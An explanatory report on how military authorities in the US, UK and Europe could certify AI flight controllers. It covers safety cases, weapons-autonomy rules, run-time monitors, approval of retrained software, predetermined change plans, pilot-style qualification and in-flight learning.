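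A British programme could therefore put its argument about a neural network and its monitor in a document it already has to write. In the US Air Force's system, the same argument would be a special method of compliance for particular criteria. But the evidence about the network is no easier to find under the British system.

British experience also shows how a safety case can go wrong. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had compiled a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 without recognising the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that people widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that this assumption had undermined the work. The Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority the following year.

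Engineers could easily make the same mistake with an AI pilot. After many successful flights, they might look for evidence that the system is safe instead of ways it could fail. An independent reviewer who tries to find flaws in the argument is probably more useful than another 50 pages of supporting evidence.

### European criteria and aircraft

Elsewhere in Europe, each country approves its own military aircraft. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart) explains that EU law excludes military aircraft from EASA's authority. The European Defence Agency set up the MAWA Forum to bring national practices closer together. The Forum's criteria give countries a shared starting point. The 2018 edition follows the structure of MIL-HDBK-516C, so a neural network would meet similar difficulties in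 Sections 14 and 15.

The European rules on tailoring are slightly more flexible. A national authority may modify an applicable criterion, though the MAWA Forum advises against it and insists that the intent stay the same. The Forum also says tailoring is not a way to relax the criteria and may make them harder to meet in military use.

De Cacqueray and colleagues, who work for Airbus, tried EASA's learning assurance process on two hypothetical military systems. One network finds a receiving aircraft in a tanker's camera images, and the other identifies military targets for a human operator. The process worked for both on paper. But the first was a level D function and the second had no safety effect, so both faced far lower demands than a network that flies a fighter would.

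The exercise revealed two military problems, the first of which is secrecy. The refuelling network's requirements covered F-15s and F-16s over sea and desert, in clear and cloudy weather. If the customer also planned to refuel over snow but could not disclose it, the developer would not train or test the network for snow. The Airbus engineers suggest involving the customer in training and filling gaps in the data with synthetic images.

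The second problem is an enemy who tries to fool the network. For target recognition, they required decoys in 10% of the ordinary images and 40% of the images used to test robustness. This would measure performance against known decoys, but an enemy could build a new kind. They conclude that EASA's specifications alone may not be enough and that Europe may need military standards for AI. Capdevila Llompart had already proposed a NATO standardisation agreement in her 2023 thesis.

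European fighters have begun flying with AI before such a standard exists. Saab flew a Gripen E under the control of Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, in three test flights in May and June 2025. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft in combat beyond visual range and told the pilot, who was on board throughout, when to fire. On the third flight, its opponent was a real Gripen D. The Gripen E keeps its flight-critical software separate from its tactical software, much like the partition on the CCA.

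France has started with AI that assists the pilot. According to AirPro News' *Dassault Aviation Flight-Tests Sovereign AI On Rafale Fighter* (2026), Dassault tested two AI cockpit algorithms for a version of the Rafale due in the 2030s. The pilot can reject a bad suggestion, as with the Collins network that recommends cruise altitudes, but cockpit software could still be safety-critical if the pilot had no time or information to check it.

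### Permission to fly and permission to use weapons

An airworthiness approval does not authorise an aircraft to choose its own targets. In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023, governs that. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

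The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. If a person selects every target, the weapon is semi-autonomous and generally does not need the senior review, but the aircraft carrying it still needs airworthiness approval. An unarmed aircraft flown by a neural network would also need airworthiness approval, but no weapons review.

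The U.S. Air Force treats carrying and releasing a weapon as airworthiness matters until the weapon is safely clear of the aircraft. A missile that hits the aircraft's own wing as it leaves is therefore an airworthiness failure, while one that separates cleanly but hits the wrong target falls under weapons safety and the rules on the use of force.

A live-fire test in July 2026 involved both human control of weapons and airworthiness. A YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 at a digital target, and Air Force Materiel Command emphasised that humans retained oversight of weapon release. That oversight would not have protected the aircraft if the launch had damaged it or upset its flight controls.

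The two reviews can share evidence. The directive requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within the area and time that the commander intends or, if it can't, to stop or ask for more input. A verified geofence could help meet that requirement and keep the aircraft away from people on the ground. But the boundaries might differ, because a missile can travel far beyond the area where the aircraft is allowed to fly.

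## Keeping approval valid when the software changes

An airworthiness approval covers only the configurations that engineers assessed, but developers want to change an AI pilot far more often than authorities usually issue approvals. Engineers reprogrammed the X-62A's agents almost daily, and a YFQ-44A switched between two companies' mission software in flight. Both aircraft relied on protection outside the software that changed. For routine service, an authority also needs a way to decide which evidence is still valid after each update and which the programme must collect again.

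### Approving a conventional change

Engineers start with a change impact analysis to find what a modification could affect. For the autopilot that limits its pitch command to 10 degrees when the altitude error exceeds 200 feet, a programmer can raise the limit to 12 degrees by editing one number. The trace from requirements to code shows which lines use that number, which tests cover those lines and which other functions read the result. Engineers rewrite the tests of the limit and review anything that depends on the pitch command, such as stall protection. They keep the evidence for the landing gear warning because nothing connects the warning to the change.

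After a software change, regression tests repeat earlier tests to check that everything else still works. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Verification of Aircraft Systems and Equipment* (2022) calls for regression analysis to decide which tests to repeat, as well as the testing itself.

The rules for military changes are in the U.S. Air Force's *Modification Airworthiness, Relatedness and Reportability Determination* (2024). They cover permanent and temporary changes to hardware, software, technical data or the way the aircraft is used. The chief engineer has to answer two questions:

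1. **Is the change related to airworthiness?** It is if engineers must verify compliance with any criterion in MIL-HDBK-516 outside Sections 4 and 14, on systems engineering and system safety.
2. **Is it reportable?** A software change is reportable if its worst hazard is a serious or high risk. Engineers get no credit for verification they have not yet done.

A reportable change goes to the technical authority. Engineers with delegated powers can approve the rest. They may treat a minor change as reportable, but not a reportable change as minor.

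If a software change alters the configuration, restrictions, intended use or accepted risks, the aircraft needs a new approval. The US Air Force can issue this as a supplement, which covers the modification and refers to the original approval for everything else. A supplement saves work only if the evidence for everything else is still valid.

### Why retraining defeats the impact analysis

A training step adjusts the weights $\theta$ in the direction that increases the expected reward $J$:

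$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \eta\,\nabla J(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size, and $\nabla J$ contains one number for each weight. Few of these numbers are exactly zero, so a single step can change nearly all 5,252 weights in the small controller described earlier. Engineers cannot trace the weights to requirements, so they cannot declare any part of the network's behaviour unchanged.

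The number of weights an update changes is a poor measure of its impact. The developer could freeze most of the network and retrain only the output layer, which has 260 weights, or 5% of the total, but the update could alter the response in any state because every command passes through that layer. A retraining run that changed every weight in the tenth decimal place would probably make no noticeable difference.

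A U.S. Air Force planning bulletin requires a description detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a modification to understand its effect on the airworthiness criteria. One sentence would be enough to describe the pitch limit. For a retrained network, the developer can supply the new training data, the reward, and the old and new weights, but a reader could not tell from these which manoeuvres had changed.

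Regression tests are still useful, though an average score can hide new faults. Suppose the old agent passes 950 of 1,000 simulated scenarios and the new one passes 970. The new agent might pass 32 scenarios that the old one failed and fail 12 that the old one passed. Engineers can study those 12, but they have no trace to follow to find similar failures in untested scenarios that fall between the tested ones.

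A solver could instead try to prove that the two networks behave almost identically throughout a region $X$:

$$\forall x \in X:\; \lVert N_{\text{new}}(x) - N_{\text{old}}(x)\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

This would be a real impact analysis for a network, and some of the old evidence might carry over if $\varepsilon$ were small enough. But small differences in commands can add up over a flight, and the proof is as hard to scale as other proofs about networks. In addition, an update meant to improve tactics has to change some commands by more than a trivial amount.

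*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes an underlying conflict between machine learning, which developers improve iteratively, and aviation standards, which call for documents to pass through fixed phases. It cites a literature review that found no single certification method sufficient at every level of criticality. The main proposals for approving updates differ in which evidence they are meant to preserve.

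### Freezing the monitor and changing the controller

The most developed proposal is to approve the run-time monitor and recovery controller once and keep them fixed while the learned controller changes. Hobbs and colleagues proposed this in their run-time assurance tutorial, and the CCA's separation of flight and mission autonomy follows a similar idea. In June 2026 Gen. John Lamontagne, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, said the service wanted to "separate the flying safety side of the airplane from the mission systems" on older aircraft too, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Eyes Faster Software Updates for More Aircraft*.

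After each update, the programme would still have to check that the new controller sends valid commands on time and cannot interfere with the monitor. It would also have to assess any danger the monitor does not cover. An update that passes all these checks can still make the aircraft less safe.

Suppose developers retrain an agent to win more simulated dogfights, and it learns to escape by diving close to the ground. The original agent triggered a recovery once in 1,000 flight hours, and one recovery in 100,000 failed. The retrained agent triggers one every 10 hours. If it also arrives in steeper dives than the original did, more of the recoveries may fail:

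| Agent | Recoveries | Recoveries that fail | Aircraft lost | Risk for an aircraft worth $10 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 in 100,000 | 1 per 100 million hours | Medium |
| Retrained, same kinds of dive | 1 per 10 hours | 1 in 100,000 | 1 per 1 million hours | Serious |
| Retrained, steeper dives | 1 per 10 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 1 per 100,000 hours | High |

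The monitor's code, tests and proofs are the same in all three rows, but its exposure has changed. The safety case, which relied on recoveries being rare and starting from familiar states, has also changed.

An update to mission software could cause an aircraft to lose its type certificate, even if nobody has changed the flight software. Under the US Air Force's rules, the programme office must notify the technical authority of a new serious or high risk that affects an existing approval. The authority may then withdraw the type certificate and replace it with a temporary, restricted flight release.

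A large increase in recoveries can be detected in fairly few flight hours. At one recovery every 10 hours, the chance of flying 30 hours without one is 5%. Confirming the original rate again takes 3,000 hours without a recovery, or 30 hours in a simulator running at 100 times real speed. The rate at which recoveries fail is harder to recheck. If the agent now reaches unfamiliar states, engineers would need about 300,000 recoveries from those states without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 100,000 fails.

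A sensible remedy is to approve the monitor together with a limit on how often it may have to act. If the accepted loss rate is $\lambda_{\text{loss}}$ and a recovery fails with probability $p$, the limit is

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{\lambda_{\text{loss}}}{p}$$

For the original figures, this gives one recovery per 1,000 hours. The retrained agent would fail regardless of how many dogfights it won. The approval would also have to specify the states from which recoveries may start, because $p$ applies only to those states.

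### Approving a class of changes in advance

An authority could go further and approve future updates before anyone has trained them, provided they stay within stated bounds and pass agreed tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does this for medical devices that use AI. Under its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan for later changes to a device's AI. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer needs no new marketing application for each change it covers (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

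The plan has three main parts, according to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*: the planned modifications, the method for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact. No military authority has published an equivalent for an AI pilot, but one might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Possible content for an AI pilot |
|---|---|
| Planned modifications | New weights only, with the same inputs, outputs, network size and flight conditions |
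| Method | Training in an approved simulator, then a fixed set of test flights and a set the developer has never used |
| Impact assessment | No more than one recovery per 1,000 hours, all from states the recovery tests covered |
| Changes that still need a full review | New sensors, weapons, airspace or types of mission |

Civil aviation has a precedent in user-modifiable software, which an operator may change within limits set at certification. An older FAA order has a chapter on approving systems that contain it. The US Air Force's rules are narrower, allowing one approval to cover several configurations if the supporting assessment included them all. This would work for three finished versions of an agent, but not for versions that do not exist yet. To approve those, the authority would have to accept the test procedure in place of assessing each version.

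*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) defines when an airborne system called Air Sight would leave its approved bounds. The triggers for recertification are:

- accuracy below the required threshold
- a change of more than 30% in the distribution of the data or in the model's architecture
- a major change in operating conditions or mission
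- a change in how the system handles uncertainty

The study tested its approach by adding random noise to the validation data. The system's predictions drifted by less than the 30% threshold for recertification. This result is weak support for using such a threshold on a fighter, because Air Sight is a level D system, adding noise to data is not the same as retraining, and a 30% shift has no fixed relationship to the probability of a crash.

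Pre-approved tests also become less reliable if developers can keep trying until something passes. Suppose an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing. If a developer submits 20 such versions whose results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The authority could limit the number of attempts, require a record of failures, and use new test scenarios each time.

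A long series of small changes can also be dangerous. If each version is allowed to trigger 5% more recoveries than the last, 50 updates could multiply the rate by more than 11. The plan should compare each version with the one the authority originally assessed, as well as with its predecessor.

### Updating the assurance argument from flight data

Both of these proposals depend on assumptions made before the update entered service. Another option is to revise the assurance argument as flight data arrives. Zheng and colleagues recommend treating specifications of learned components as "evolving, versioned assurance artefacts" that change with the model, its training data and the evidence from operation. Collins Aerospace and its partners in DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme have worked on computer-checkable assurance cases that cover behaviour at design time and in flight.

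In such an argument, each piece of evidence would list the software versions and assumptions it depends on. When an agent changes, the computer would flag any out-of-date evidence. Rowanhill and colleagues wrote an argument for a network behind a safety filter. Retraining that network would not affect the derivation of the barrier functions, but engineers would have to repeat the simulations of the network and filter together.

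Flight data could also reveal that a claim was wrong. Suppose the claim is at most one recovery per 1,000 hours, and the fleet has six in its first 2,000 hours. If the true rate were one per 1,000 hours, the chance of six or more would be about 1.7%. That would justify restricting flights while engineers investigated. Similarly, where a programme cannot show compliance because suitable AI standards do not exist, the Military Aviation Authority expects the safety case to include mechanisms for monitoring performance for "counter-evidence of system Safety".

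The US Air Force already requires programmes to update an approval when operations reveal a new risk. To extend a flight release, a programme must also report the hours flown, any Class A mishaps (the most serious kind) and any new risks. The list does not include interventions by a monitor. These would be much more useful for a learned controller because they should reveal a problem before an aircraft is lost.

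Frequent updates make flight data less useful because each version flies fewer hours. The 150-aircraft fleet from earlier examples flies about 123 hours a day. If its agent changed daily, a version with ten times the claimed rate of recoveries would still have about a 29% chance of completing its only day without a recovery. Pooling data from several versions would give more hours, but it could hide one bad version among many good ones.

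The argument's owners can also misuse it by counting every successful flight as support while explaining away the failures, much as the Nimrod's engineers assumed that the aircraft was safe. An authority can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which results will lead it to restrict or ground the aircraft. Zheng and colleagues still list certification over a system's whole life as an open research problem.

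### Examining the software like a pilot

Human pilots also change as they learn and forget, and they qualify without anyone inspecting how their brains work. Some people have therefore proposed qualifying an AI pilot through graded tasks, supervised experience and periodic checks. The most detailed study of this idea is *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020), a University of Maryland thesis by a naval officer.

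When the US Navy clears an aircraft to fly, it certifies that a qualified pilot can use it safely. Engineers assess the aircraft, but qualifying the pilot is largely a matter of trust. To become an aircraft commander, a helicopter pilot has to log a minimum number of hours, demonstrate the procedures and pass an oral board. The commanding officer then decides whether to trust the pilot's judgement in unexpected situations. Without a pilot, this part of the safety case is missing, and Costello found no approved process to replace it.

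Costello's method begins by breaking a pilot's task into requirements. Costello's example is landing a helicopter in a confined, unprepared area, where pilots check the size and slope of the site, the wind, the elevation, the escape route and the available power. Costello turned these checks into a formal specification and analysed it with a theorem prover. The resulting protocol is meant to keep the aircraft within its flight clearance. It has eight yes-or-no assessments, which give 256 possible outcomes.

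The thesis then analyses flight tests of an autonomous helicopter system, AACUS/TALOS, which flew with a safety pilot. The helicopter landed in a field, at a simulated forward base, and later in a full brownout, when dust hides the ground. The testers also drove a golf cart into a landing zone to see whether the system would break off its approach.

The aircraft completed the task under controlled conditions but failed in conditions nobody had anticipated. On 12 December 2017, it approached trees at a height the safety pilot thought might be unsafe. The next day, at roughly the same place, it climbed to a safe height. On 23 January 2018, its picture of the surroundings was wrong, and it would have hit trees if the safety pilot had not taken control. An examiner who had watched only the 13 December flight might have approved the aircraft.

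A qualification could also lapse when an aircraft's sensors deteriorate. Costello simulated an uncrewed fighter that used radar and an infrared sensor to locate an approaching aircraft. He ran all 729 combinations of three error levels for six measurements: direction, elevation and range from each sensor. He then used the results to derive formulas that predict the error in the target's position at 20 and 10 nautical miles. Formulas like these could be used before flight to check whether the sensors were good enough for a given task.

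Pilot-style tests suit software in some ways. A computer can run thousands of simulated tests overnight, and a qualification for one frozen network applies to every identical copy in the same type of aircraft. Test pilots also have scales for scoring their opinions, including one developed for automatic carrier landings that rates their confidence in the system.

Passing a test is weaker evidence for a network than for a person. Examiners can judge a pilot from a few flights because they know a lot about how people learn and make mistakes, but they have no comparable experience with networks. Passing 50 out of 50 independent tasks would show, with 95% confidence, only that a network's failure rate is below about 6% per task.

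Retraining weakens the analogy further. A pilot who learns to use a new missile does not normally forget how to land, but a network can lose an old skill while learning a new one because both depend on the same weights. Each retrained version is closer to a new pilot than to an old one with extra experience, so it should take the whole examination again. The examination would also not answer Costello's question about responsibility, since no pilot would be accountable for an unexpected outcome.

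### Learning in flight

The most ambitious proposal is to let the controller keep learning in flight, as long as a monitor limits what it can change. Collins and its partners list "safety-aware constraints on run-time adaptation" among the technologies in their DARPA project. The demonstration they describe used a taxiing network with a simulated defect, so it tested the monitor's response to bad output but not learning in flight.

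One possible design adds a small learned correction to the command of a fixed, verified controller:

$$u = u_{\text{fixed}} + \Delta, \qquad |\Delta| \le \delta$$

If the fixed controller commands 3 g and the limit $\delta$ on the network's correction is 0.3 g, the aircraft receives a command between 2.7 and 3.3 g whatever the network has learned. Such corrections might help an aircraft with a damaged wing. Engineers would verify that the aircraft stays stable for every permitted correction, including one that switches rapidly between its extremes. In flight, the monitor would enforce the limit and stop the learning if the corrections became erratic. The approval would cover the fixed controller, the limit and the learning algorithm, and the programme would have to repeat the verification if any of them changed.

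The limit on each command does not guarantee a safe flight. A network that learned from an iced-over sensor could apply a wrong correction for an hour without exceeding 0.3 g. It could also start to fly closer to the monitor's limits, as the retrained agent did in the earlier example, but here no one would test the change before it took effect. After a month, 150 aircraft could have 150 different networks, so evidence from one would be of little use in assessing another.

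Older control systems that adjusted themselves in flight also posed this danger. In 1967 an X-15 research aircraft broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Its adaptive control system, which contained no neural network, had begun to oscillate during the descent and failed to reduce its gains as the air grew denser.

The Military Aviation Authority recommends that early uses of machine learning keep their models fixed in service. For uncrewed aircraft outside its full certification process, it says an adaptive system in a safety-related function would probably leave a gap in assurance. It suggests filling that gap with a safety net, a manual override, a "kill" switch or restrictions on operations. A programme can get much of the benefit of learning in service, with less risk, by recording data in flight, retraining on the ground and testing the new model before release.

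### Rules and timings in 2025 and 2026

Neither the US Air Force nor the UK Military Aviation Authority appears to have published a procedure for approving a retrained AI flight controller. *MAA regulatory notices (RN)* shows that the British guidance on AI, from October 2025, was still in force alongside notices issued in 2026. The United States applies its general rules for modifications, which do not mention retraining.

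The available timings are also incomplete. Lamontagne said that older aircraft sometimes go 18 months between software updates. Air & Space Forces Magazine contrasts this with "fast and frequent" updates on the CCA but gives no figure. In April 2024 the Department of the Air Force reported a 77% improvement in the time needed for software updates on the T-7A, a crewed training jet, after it partly adopted a streamlined approval route for contractor-owned aircraft. The department did not say how many days an update took.

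In March 2026, the software company Defense Unicorns helped update the software on an F-22 at Edwards Air Force Base. Its chief executive, Rob Slaughter, said the update took minutes. That time covered installation but not the engineering review and tests needed to approve the software. The Air Force has not published how long it took to approve any update to the CCA's mission autonomy.
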